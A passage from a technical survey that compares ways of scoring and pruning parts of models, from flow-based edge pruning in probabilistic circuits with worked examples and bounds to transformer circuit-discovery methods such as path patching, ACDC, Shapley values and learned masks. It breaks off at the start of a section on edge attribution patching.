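The example is X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 0, X₄ = 1. The forward pass gives

Q₁ = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and Q₂ = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

S₁ = 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.388

S₂ = 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.066

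P₁ = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.388 = 0.279

P₂ = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.066 = 0.0139

R = 0.4 × 0.279 + 0.6 × 0.0139 = 0.120

In the backward pass, P₁ receives a flow of 0.4 × 0.279 / 0.120 = 0.931, and P₂ receives the remaining 0.069. Each passes its flow to the sum unit below it, which divides that flow between Q₁ and Q₂. For example, the edge from Q₂ into S₁ receives 0.931 × 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.388 = 0.0096.

The last column of the table gives the likelihood after deleting one edge and renormalising, which means dividing the sum unit's remaining weights by their total so that they again add up to 1.

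| Edge | Weight | Top-down probability | Flow | Likelihood after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ → R | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.931 | 0.014 |
| P₂ → R | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.069 | 0.279 |
| Q₁ → S₁ | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.921 | 0.014 |
| Q₂ → S₁ | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.0096 | 0.147 |
| Q₁ → S₂ | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| Q₂ → S₂ | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.019 | 0.172 |

Pruning by weight or by top-down probability would remove Q₁ → S₂, and the likelihood would fall from 0.120 to 0.114. Pruning by flow would remove Q₂ → S₁ instead, and the likelihood would rise to 0.147.

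Deleting the edge from S₁ to Q₂ raises the likelihood of this example because the weights are renormalised. Renormalising raises the weight of Q₁ in S₁ from 0.8 to 1, and Q₁ gives the example a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.02 for Q₂. Without renormalising, the likelihood would fall slightly, from 0.1201 to 0.1189. In general, deleting one edge and renormalising raises the likelihood of an example whenever the deleted input gives it a lower probability than the sum unit as a whole does.

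Since the model's probabilities must still add up to 1, other examples become less likely. When all four variables are 0, deleting Q₂ → S₁ lowers the likelihood from 0.143 to 0.106. The edge's flow on this example is 0.29, while the flow of Q₁ → S₂ is only 0.007. On a dataset of these two examples, the average flows are 0.150 for Q₂ → S₁ and 0.029 for Q₁ → S₂, so pruning by flow would remove the same edge as pruning by weight magnitude.

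The table also shows that the edge with the smallest flow isn't always the best to remove. Deleting P₂ → R would raise the likelihood of the original example to 0.279, even though that edge has seven times the flow of Q₂ → S₁. This is because flow measures what the model loses when an edge is deleted, but not what it regains through renormalising.

### How much a removal can cost

Dang and colleagues state two theorems about the drop in average log-likelihood, with D as the dataset and |D| as its size. For a single edge (n,c) with weight θ, the drop after renormalising is exactly

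ΔLL = (1/|D|) × sum over x of log[(1 − θ) / (1 − θ + θF_n(x) − F(n,c)(x))],

which is at most

−(1/|D|) × sum over x of log(1 − F(n,c)(x)).

In the example, Q₁ → S₂ has θ = 0.1, a unit flow of 0.0693 and an edge flow of 0.0504. The exact formula gives a drop of 0.0495, which matches the fall from 0.120 to 0.114. The upper bound is 0.0517.

The second theorem covers a set E of several edges. Let s(x) be the sum of their flows on example x. If s(x) is below 1 for every example in D, then

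ΔLL ≤ −(1/|D|) × sum over x of log(1 − s(x)).

Dang and colleagues prove both theorems by induction, working up through the model from the deleted edges to the root. Another way to see why the bounds hold is to list everything that sampling could have done. Choosing one input at each sum unit, and following all the inputs of each product unit, picks out a sub-tree of the model. Each sub-tree contributes the product of its weights and input probabilities to the likelihood, and the likelihood is the sum of these contributions. The worked example has four sub-trees:

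| Choice at the root | Choice below | Contribution | Share of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Q₁ | 0.1106 | 92.1% |
| P₁ | Q₂ | 0.0012 | 1.0% |
| P₂ | Q₁ | 0.0060 | 5.0% |
| P₂ | Q₂ | 0.0023 | 1.9% |

An edge's flow is the total share of the sub-trees that use it. Deleting a set of edges removes every sub-tree that uses at least one of them. The lost share is therefore at most the sum of the edges' flows, and it is less if some sub-tree uses more than one of them. For example, P₂ → R and Q₁ → S₂ have flows that sum to 0.120, but deleting both loses only 0.069 because every sub-tree that uses Q₁ → S₂ also uses P₂ → R.

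Renormalising then divides the surviving weights by a number no greater than 1, so no surviving contribution shrinks. The new likelihood is therefore at least (1 − s(x)) times the old one, and taking logarithms and averaging over the dataset gives the bound. This argument requires every contribution to be non-negative. If some were negative, deleting a small one could disrupt the cancellation between much larger ones, which is the main difficulty with other kinds of network.

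The requirement that s(x) stay below 1 is strict. Deleting P₁ → R and Q₁ → S₁ gives a summed flow of 1.85, so the theorem no longer applies, although the model still gives the example some probability through P₂. In larger models, the flows on one example add up to the number of sum units that sampling passes through, which may be several hundred for an image. The flows of the deleted edges must still total less than 1 on every image in the dataset.

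In deterministic probabilistic circuits, at most one input of each sum unit is above zero on any complete example, so every edge flow is either 0 or 1. The condition therefore limits the bound to edges that no example in the dataset uses. Deleting an edge that an example does use reduces that example's likelihood to zero. *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications* (2025) warns that pruning the smallest weights can make a model's output zero, and proposes a compression method for deterministic models that keeps the graph intact.

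#### The ranking score is not a bound

The bound for several edges doesn't split into one number per edge, because of the logarithm. Finding the best set of a given size would mean testing a huge number of combinations. Dang and colleagues therefore use the first term of the series

−log(1 − s) = s + s²/2 + s³/3 + …

Averaging s(x) over the dataset gives the summed flow of the deleted edges divided by |D|. Each edge therefore has its own score, and the edges with the lowest scores can be deleted first. But the omitted terms are all positive unless s is zero, so this average is below the bound. At s = 0.1 the bound is 0.105, and at s = 0.9 it is 2.3.

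The real drop in log-likelihood can also exceed the score. Suppose the root has two inputs with weights of 0.01 and 0.99, which give an example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The edge with the small weight has a flow of 0.90, but deleting it lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware for running probabilistic and logical models, and shrinks the models beforehand by deleting the edges with the smallest total flow. In hidden Markov models, which describe sequences through a series of hidden states, this means deleting transitions that are consistently improbable given the data. The paper justifies this by stating that the average log-likelihood drops by at most the average flow. The example above contradicts that claim, although the average flow approximates the drop accurately when the flows are small.

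If ε is the largest summed flow on any example, dividing the average flow by 1 − ε still gives a valid upper bound on the drop. With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 11% larger than the average flow.

Averaging can also put edges in the wrong order. In a dataset of ten examples, suppose one edge has a flow of 0.12 on every example, and another has a flow of 0.99 on one example and 0 on the rest. Their averages are 0.12 and 0.099, so the second edge is removed first, even though its bound is 0.46 and the first edge's is only 0.13. Average flow is therefore best at finding edges that contribute little to every example, and less reliable for edges that a few examples depend on.

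### Pruning experiments

Many weights in the models in these experiments are near zero. In one model with 2.18 million parameters, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, Dang and colleagues found that 54% of the weights were below 0.001 and 76% were below 0.01. They then compared three ways of choosing which edges to delete from an MNIST model: at random, by smallest weight, and by smallest flow. Deleting by weight and deleting by flow both worked reasonably well, but deleting by flow reduced the likelihood less as the share of deleted edges grew. It could remove up to 80% of the parameters with little loss in likelihood.

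They also compare the actual drop with the average flow of the deleted edges, and report a close match over a wide range of pruning levels. The plot uses a logarithmic scale spanning several orders of magnitude, so it would not show moderate differences. Still, the match suggests that the score is useful even in cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Weight does fairly well here partly because of how training works. Dang and colleagues train with expectation-maximisation, which repeatedly replaces each weight by

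new θ_c|n = F(n,c)(D) / F_n(D),

the share of the unit's total flow that comes through the edge. Suppose training has continued until the weights stop changing. An edge's total flow is then its weight times the total flow of the sum unit it enters. Within a single sum unit, weight and flow therefore give the same ranking on the training data. They differ only when we compare edges into different units, some of which the data uses far more than others.

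Applying the same equation from the root downwards shows that, in a model trained to this point, the average flow of every edge over the training data equals its top-down probability. Measuring flow on that data therefore adds no information. Dang and colleagues smoothed the weights and stopped training early, so flow and top-down probability may differ in their models. Flow is much more informative on a different dataset, such as one that contains only sevens, and this use is also closer to the aim of circuit discovery.

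Dang and colleagues' most striking result, a compression of 80–98% across several versions of MNIST and similar datasets, came from a different procedure. They repeatedly deleted 5%, 10% or 30% of the parameters and trained the rest further, for as long as the final log-likelihood stayed within 1% of the original. The result therefore depends on retraining, like the 90% figure for image models. They did not repeat the procedure with random or weight-based pruning, so it is hard to say how much of the compression is due to flow.

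The 1% also refers to log-likelihood on the training data, so it understates the change in probability. An MNIST model that needs 1.2 bits per pixel gives a typical image a log-likelihood of about −650. A 1% loss lowers this by 6.5, which makes the image several hundred times less probable. That may be acceptable in a generative model, since even the best models give any particular image a tiny probability.

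Compressing a large model gave better results than training a model of the same final size from scratch. Dang and colleagues also used pruning to find better models. They deleted 75% of the parameters, restored the original size by duplicating every remaining unit with some random noise, and trained again. After several rounds, the MNIST model needed 1.14 bits per pixel, compared with 1.20 for the earlier method that provided their starting structure. This suggests that the deleted edges were of little use, since the same number of parameters could be used better elsewhere in the model.

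### Worst-case edge bounds

An average over a dataset gives no guarantee about a particular input. Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck (2021) had earlier developed a score that does, in *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations*. They used it to solve marginal MAP, the problem of finding the most probable setting of some variables, summing over all possible values of the others. This problem is NP-hard even for probabilistic circuits that can quickly compute the probability of any one setting.

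For each edge, the method calculates an upper bound on the probability of any setting that uses it. If this bound is below the probability of a known setting, no setting that uses the edge can be the most probable, so deleting the edge doesn't change the answer.

The calculation also takes a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass finds an upper bound on each unit's output. If every setting of the chosen variables leaves only one input of a sum unit above zero, the unit's bound is its largest weighted input. For other sum units, the bound is the weighted sum of the inputs. The backward pass computes how much the root's bound falls if the setting has to use a given edge.

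In Choi and colleagues' small example, the root's limit is 0.558. One sum unit can output at most 0.9, but only 0.1 through a particular edge. The weights between this unit and the root multiply to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the limit for that edge is

0.558 − 0.42 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.222.

A setting with probability 0.256 is already known, so the edge can be deleted. Deleting two edges without renormalising leaves a model in which a single forward pass finds the best setting, which has probability 0.378.

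Larger models need more than one round of pruning. Choi and colleagues' solver alternates pruning with splitting the model on one variable, which can double its size but tightens the limits. They tested it on 400 problems using models of 20 datasets, allowing an hour for each problem. The better of their two versions solved 386, compared with 229 for an existing search-based solver. In one run they examined closely, the model ended up smaller than it began, despite the splitting.

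These worst-case limits can disagree with average flow. An edge that matters for one rare example may have almost no average flow but a worst-case limit high enough to keep it from being pruned. An edge that many low-probability examples depend on may have high average flow, because flow measures the share of each example's own likelihood, yet be irrelevant to finding the most probable setting. The worst-case guarantee preserves only the best answer to one question, and the pruned model may give badly wrong probabilities for everything else.

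In *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, Leland and Choi (2025) use a related kind of pruning in a proof. They remove every setting of the n variables that has a probability below 1/2^(n+1) under a deterministic model, and show that the remaining settings are still close to the set they want to represent. This helps them prove that some distributions with a small probabilistic circuit can't even be approximated by a small deterministic one.

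### Heavily used units and sharp units

Flow measures how much an example depends on a unit, which may not be the right basis for every choice between units. Suresh and colleagues studied how to stop probabilistic circuits from overfitting, or learning details of the training data that don't carry over to new data. An existing method penalises sharpness, a measure of how strongly the log-likelihood curves as the weights change. They proved that the contribution of a sum unit to this measure is

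T_n(x) = F_n(x)² × t_n(x),

where t_n(x), the local sharpness, is the sum of (p_c(x) / p_n(x))² over the unit's inputs. The formula separates global from local importance exactly. A unit can have a large contribution because its own mixture is sharp, or simply because examples use it a lot.

The flow factor gives much more weight to units near the root. Each sum unit divides its flow among its inputs, so if no input receives more than half, a unit below ten such divisions has a flow of at most 0.001 along that path. Flow doesn't depend on depth alone, because product units don't reduce it and a unit that feeds many others can receive it along several paths. In one trained model, the root had the largest contribution even though its local sharpness was the lowest of the units that Suresh and colleagues singled out. A much deeper unit was nearly a thousand times as sharp but contributed almost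 nothing.

This preference for the top of the model makes sense for pruning, because deleting a deep unit that an example hardly uses has little effect. But it didn't help in deciding where to apply the penalty. In tests on two datasets, penalising only the units with the largest contributions T_n lowered the log-likelihood on new data. Choosing the same number of units by local sharpness left the log-likelihood unchanged on one dataset and slightly improved it on the other.

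## Measuring importance by removing parts, singly and together

In a probabilistic circuit, one backward pass gives the exact effect of deleting any single edge. Ordinary networks offer no such shortcut, so the direct way to measure the effect is to remove the edge, run the network again and compare the metric. Averaged over N pairs of original and counterfactual inputs, the removal effect of an edge e is

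removal effect = (1/N) × sum over pairs (x, x′) of [m(x) − m(x, with e taking its value from x′)],

where m is the metric. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this formula for a single input and calls the operation path patching. To patch the edge from u to v:

1. Run the network on the counterfactual x′ and store z′_u, the output of u.
2. Run the network on the original x, storing z_u and recording the metric.
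3. Run it on x again, but give v its usual input minus z_u plus z′_u. Every other component still receives z_u.
4. Let all later components recompute from what they now receive, and record the metric again.
5. Subtract the new metric from the old one, and average the result over all pairs.

The score is global because the change passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the metric. We can remove a whole component by replacing its output on all its outgoing edges at once. Measuring all 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small takes 32,000 modified runs per pair.

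### Choosing the replacement

The replacement doesn't have to come from a counterfactual. Each choice of replacement measures something different, and the scores differ on the three-edge example. The scores below are drops in y on the original input.

| Replacement | What the removal effect measures | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What the output loses if the edge carries nothing | 0 | 10 | 2 |
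| Mean | How much it matters that this input differs from the average | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | What the edge contributes to the difference between two inputs | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | What the output loses without the edge's information about the input | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks b first, as activation times weight did. The other replacements leave b's constant 10 in place. Replacing c with its mean of 0.5 leaves half of its contribution in the output. Because this network is linear, the mean is also the constant that minimises the average squared error, so mean and optimal ablation agree.

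In a nonlinear network, a unit's measured importance can depend on which constant replaces it. Suppose a unit z is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the output is |z|, which is always 1. Mean ablation sets z to 0, a value it never takes, and the output drops to 0. Fixing z at 1 would leave the output unchanged.

A replacement can thus do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion takes away information that the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never came up in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a unit's activation with

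a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(model with the unit fixed at a, full model).

The loss L is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because the loss of a random replacement is an average over constants, and at least one constant must have a loss no higher than that average. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

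On the indirect-object task, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 33% of its loss under mean ablation, and 18% of its loss when the replacement came from a random other input. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a constant, which carries no information about the individual input, so missing information can't explain the additional loss under the other methods. Most of the loss under those methods therefore came from the replacement value.

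The ablation methods differed less in their rankings than in the sizes of the effects they measured. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. One concern is that the optimal constants are trained on the task itself. If most answers in a dataset are the same word, a trained constant can push the output towards that word and make the removed unit look less important.

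Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer zero ablation because it is the strictest test. They point out that a patched activation often still carries information about the original input, including the sentence's grammar in the indirect-object task. They report that circuits from earlier studies perform close to chance when everything outside them is set to zero. This is good evidence that those circuits can't complete the sentence by themselves. But the earlier studies were designed to find what separates one sentence from another, and a circuit can account for that difference while relying on the rest of the network for the grammar.

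Conmy and colleagues found that neither zero ablation nor counterfactuals are always better. They tested ACDC on two small transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from known programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation but not with counterfactuals. On a small model that completes Python documentation, counterfactuals worked better. At the same threshold, they gave a circuit of 98 edges with a KL divergence of 0.67 from the full model, while zero ablation gave 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35.

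The compiled models also show that a counterfactual can hide components. Some respond only to an item's position in a list, which is the same in both inputs, so Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position signals in the counterfactual to find them. The choice of ablation also affects comparisons between methods. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods.

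### When single removals mislead

Even with a suitable replacement, removing one edge at a time can fail badly if two edges can stand in for each other. Consider

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

with a = b = 1 on the original input and a = b = 0 on the counterfactual.

| Edges removed | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 1 |

Both edges have a removal effect of 0, the same as an edge that does nothing. If we discard every edge with a removal effect of 0, we discard both and lose the whole behaviour.

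This network computes a logical OR. A logical AND causes the opposite error. With y = ReLU(a + b − 1) and the same inputs, removing either edge lowers y from 1 to 0. The two effects add up to 2, but removing both edges lowers y by only 1. In general, the effects of single removals add up to the effect of a joint removal only if the parts don't interact, as in the three-edge example.

### ACDC's greedy search

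ACDC partly solves this problem by testing each edge in a network from which it has already removed others. The procedure is:

1. Start with all the edges, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. At the first component, temporarily give one incoming edge its counterfactual value. All the edges removed so far keep their counterfactual values too.
3. Run the network on the dataset and compute the average KL divergence between its output and the full model's.
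4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then for each earlier component in turn.

If ACDC tests a first in the OR network, it removes a because the output doesn't change. Removing b would then take y to 0, so it keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Either circuit works, but neither shows that the missing edge would have done just as well. Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers before edges from earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so they are a poor reason to keep one head over another. They report that the order changed the results on one task, continuing a repeated sequence.

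The threshold strongly affects the circuit's size. On the indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Lowering it to about 0.004 left 443 edges. This circuit included the heads that make the correct name less likely, but also many heads that the earlier study had not mentioned. The threshold also limits only the increase in divergence from each removal, so a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.001 raise it by 1 in total.

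The original ACDC algorithm prunes an edge when its signed effect is below the threshold, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as using the absolute size of the effect. The original therefore also prunes any edge whose removal brings the output closer to the full model's, so the choice of metric matters. If the goal is a high logit difference, removing a head that opposes the right answer counts as an improvement. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads at every threshold with the logit difference but found them at very low thresholds with KL divergence.

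ACDC tests each edge once, and each test runs the network over the whole dataset. The number of runs therefore grows linearly with the number of edges, though *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes ACDC's complexity as quadratic. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took more than five hours on an H100 GPU for 200 indirect-object examples and more than eleven hours for 400. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges in the same kind of graph, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 small.

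Removing edges in batches takes fewer runs, but risks cutting two edges that can replace each other. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that removes up to 30 edges at a time, with one run per batch. The policy rescores the remaining edges after each pick within a batch, so it can learn not to cut both edges of such a pair. A single policy trained on twelve behaviours also found circuits for seven others, but a separate search for each behaviour does better on both circuit size and compute.

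### Shapley values

ACDC's result depends on the order because it tries only one. The Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the drop in the metric from removing a set of units S, the Shapley value of unit i is

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(the units before i, together with i) − v(the units before i)].

The OR network has two possible orders:

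| Order of removal | Drop when a goes | Drop when b goes |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each edge has a Shapley value of ½. The values always add up to the drop from removing everything, here 1, so redundant parts no longer disappear from the ranking. But the edges in the AND network also have Shapley values of ½, so the values don't show whether the behaviour needs both edges or only one.

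Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the effect of removing every possible set of units. There are 2ⁿ sets for n units, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In practice, researchers estimate the values by drawing a random order, removing the units one by one, and recording how much the metric drops at each step. One pass through the 144 heads takes 144 runs and gives one measurement for every head. Averaging over more orders reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so 100 orders, or 14,400 runs, make the estimates ten times as precise as a single order.

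Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou developed in 2020 for image and other networks, reduces this work in two ways. When removing units in a given order, it stops once the network's performance falls close to chance and counts the remaining units in that order as having no effect. It also stops measuring a unit once the estimate is precise enough to show whether the unit is among the top k, and uses the remaining runs for units that are still uncertain. Li and Janson note that Ghorbani and Zou removed a unit by replacing its activation with the mean, so their values also depend on that choice.

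Random orders also measure units under conditions that may have little to do with circuit discovery. On average, half of the other units are already missing when a unit is removed. A circuit with 1% of the edges has to work with the other 99% ablated, and an edge may matter far more or far less in that setting. Single removals are limited too, since they measure an edge only while everything else is intact.

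### Backup heads in language models

Some parts of language models take over when others are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, copied the indirect object's name to the output instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that disables random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for such redundancy.

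A backup differs from an edge in the OR network because it may do little until something else fails. To see what this changes, let s be a signal that is 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, and let

a = s, b = ReLU(s − a), y = a + b.

On the original input, a supplies the whole output and b is silent.

| Removed | b | y | Drop in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | – |
| Component a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
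| Component b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Components a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the edge from a to y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The drops are the same as in the OR network, so each component's Shapley value is again ½. Component b therefore gets half the credit for an output it contributed nothing to. That makes sense if we want to know what the network could rely on, but not if we want to know what produced this output.

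The last row shows an advantage of measuring edges. If we cut only the edge from a to y, b still receives the original value of a and stays inactive, so the removal effect is 1. Removing all of a also cuts the edge from a to b, which activates the backup, b.

Because circuits may leave out backups, an edge can matter more inside a circuit than in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues ablated edges of their circuits one at a time, both in the circuit and in the full model. Every edge that had a clear effect in the full model also had one in the circuit. But some edges with no effect in the full model slightly changed the circuit's output, which the researchers suggest may be due to missing backups.

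### Learned masks

Learned masks evaluate many removals together. Each edge has a mask that is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if it replaces the edge's value, and the aim is to find the masks that minimise

KL divergence between the full model and the circuit + λ × number of edges kept.

The constant λ works as a price. An edge is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the divergence by more than λ, given all the other edges in the circuit. There are 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings for 32,000 edges, far too many to try. Researchers therefore let each mask α take any value between 0 and 1, which mixes the two activations:

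input to v = sum over u of [α_uv × z_u + (1 − α_uv) × z′_u].

The output now changes smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can adjust them all at once. The model's weights stay fixed. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Rounding can fail if many masks end up between 0 and 1. In the OR network, a and b equal their own masks, so y is 1 whenever the two masks add up to at least 1. If the penalty is the sum of the masks, masks of 1 and 0 have the same penalty as masks of 0.5 and 0.5. Rounding 0.5 and 0.5 with a threshold of 0.6 removes both edges and changes y to 0. Penalising the number of masks above zero avoids this, because the penalty for 1 and 0 is then half the penalty for 0.5 and 0.5. But that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent.

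The usual solution is to make the masks random during training. Each mask comes from a hard concrete distribution, which works as follows. A learnable number θ shifts a random draw up or down, and a sigmoid function turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The method stretches this range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts off everything below 0 or above 1, so many masks are exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a mask is above zero does change smoothly with θ. With the settings that Haider and colleagues use, it is

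probability that α > 0 = sigmoid(θ + 1.58).

The probability of keeping an edge is 0.83 at θ = 0 and 0.08 at θ = −4. Summing this probability over all edges gives the expected number of edges kept, which can serve as the penalty.

#### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues apply this to edges. They set a target for the share of edges to remove, raise it gradually during training, and adjust the penalty to match, rather than choosing λ by hand. They had difficulty removing enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. At the end of training, they choose the rounding threshold so that the share of masks rounded to 1 equals the average mask value. This threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.

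They tested the method on indirect-object sentences built from 30 templates. In these 2024 results, Edge Pruning could remove 98.8% of GPT-2 small's edges and stay as faithful as ACDC's circuit with 96.8% removed. That leaves roughly 390 edges instead of 1,040. The methods were much closer on sentences built from a single template, at least for larger circuits. With about 96.6% of the edges removed, the results on the larger set of templates were:

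| Training examples | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, time | Edge Pruning, KL divergence | Edge Pruning, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.25 | 2,756 s |
| 400 | 0.88 | 40,759 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s |
| 100,000 | – | – | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's running time barely grows with dataset size because the number of training steps stays the same. But it needs a lot of memory because each component receives its own mixture of activations, which requires storing all earlier outputs separately instead of adding them into one stream. On CodeLlama-13B, finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. One of these circuits kept 1,041 of the 3.9 million edges and evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

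Training the masks together can also preserve parts that look unimportant individually. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, studied the heads that keep the Name Movers from attending to the wrong name. A gradient estimate of removal effects gave these heads low scores, and small circuits based on it left some of them out. Gu and colleagues instead used the estimate only to discard the least promising edges, then applied Edge Pruning to the rest. The resulting circuit kept all four of these heads, and the search took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921. They tested only this task on GPT-2 small.

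#### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson use a different kind of random mask. For each edge, they keep an estimate θ of the probability that it belongs to the best circuit. On each input, with probability θ(1 − θ), the edge's mask is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1; otherwise it is exactly 0 or 1. Only the intermediate values contribute to the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The edges whose membership is most uncertain receive these values most often, on a quarter of inputs when θ = 0.5 but only 1% when θ = 0.99.

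Sampling evenly has a useful property. If L(α) is the loss as a function of one mask while the others stay fixed, then

average of L′(α) over α from 0 to 1 = L(1) − L(0),

which is the exact change in the loss from restoring the edge. The other masks vary from one input to the next, so each update approximates an edge's removal effect averaged over many possible circuits. Shapley values are also averages over many combinations of missing parts, but here the sampling concentrates on circuits that have done well so far.

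On the indirect-object task, this method found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22 under counterfactual ablation. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to get equally close to the full model. Mask training also works with optimal ablation, because gradient descent can train the replacement constants along with the masks. This would be impractical for ACDC, which would have to train new constants for every edge it tests. With 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best one under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower loss than the best one under replacement from random inputs.

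#### Masks on components and neurons

Haider and colleagues put masks on components instead of edges. A transformer layer has masks for its attention and MLP blocks, for each head and for individual neurons. If a block's mask is 0 after training, the method removes the block and everything inside it. The final rounding keeps a unit if its mask is more likely than not to be above zero. Because each unit has only one mask, the method doesn't have to store a separate mixture of activations for every connection. It used at most a third as much memory as the alternatives and could handle the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on a single 40 GB GPU.

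On the indirect-object task, the node-level method removed 76% of GPT-2 small's heads, half of its MLP layers and most of its neurons. Edge Pruning removed 43% of the heads and no MLP layers. This comparison favours the node-level method, because a component counts as kept under Edge Pruning even if most of its connections are cut. The two circuits were about equally accurate, at 95.8% and 95.2%, but the node-level circuit was further from the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17. This may be partly because the node-level method's training objective also rewards a clear margin between the right and wrong names, and removing heads that lower the right answer's score can widen that margin.

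Any method that optimises masks could find a circuit that works but that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by training component masks on networks with scrambled weights. Mask training could still improve the metric on these networks with zero ablation and, to a lesser extent, with counterfactuals. Haider and colleagues raise a similar concern about zero and mean ablation, so they use counterfactuals. The comparison of edges inside and outside Edge Pruning's circuits is some evidence against this concern, because the edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuits.

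### Is a mask value an importance score?

Training pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, so the value indicates whether an edge belongs to the circuit rather than how important the edge is. In the OR network, the best solution gives one edge a mask of 1 and the other a mask of 0, although the two edges are interchangeable. The second edge gets a 0 only because the circuit doesn't need it once it has the first.

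Real circuits show the same ambiguity. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning twelve times on each of three tasks, changing only the random starting point. The circuits for each task were almost the same size and about equally faithful, but some edges had a mask of 1 in one run and 0 in another. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50–70% of the edges that appeared in either one. Two circuits of equal size with that much overlap each contain roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the other's edges.

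Counting how often an edge survives over many runs would give a more informative score. In the OR network, each edge should survive about half the time, which matches its Shapley value. In the AND network, both edges would survive every time, so the count would distinguish the two networks, which Shapley values can't do. The count would still not measure effect size, because an edge whose effect is only slightly above the penalty λ could survive as reliably as one the whole behaviour depends on.

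Yu and colleagues instead change the objective, adding a penalty if the rest of the network can still perform the task without the circuit. In the OR network, this forces both edges into the circuit, because either of them would keep y at 1 if it stayed outside. The circuit is larger because it has to include alternatives as well as the parts it strictly needs, but a mask of 0 is then stronger evidence that an edge is unimportant.

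Even perfect scores for individual edges couldn't replace the search for a good set of edges. Let y = ReLU(a + b − 1) + 0.6c, with all three units at 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. The best one-edge circuit keeps c and gives 0.6. The best two-edge circuit keeps a and b and gives 1, while c with either of the others gives 0.6. No single ranking of the edges produces both circuits, because c would have to rank first for the one-edge circuit and last for the two-edge circuit.

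## Gradient estimates of the effect of removal

Gradient methods estimate the effects of removing every edge from a few runs, instead of one run per edge. The gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as an activation changes. Multiplying that rate by the difference between the replacement and the original activation estimates how much the replacement would change the metric. The estimate is exact if the rate is constant between the original value and the replacement. In a real network the rate usually varies, and most later methods are designed to correct for that.

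### Edge attribution patching

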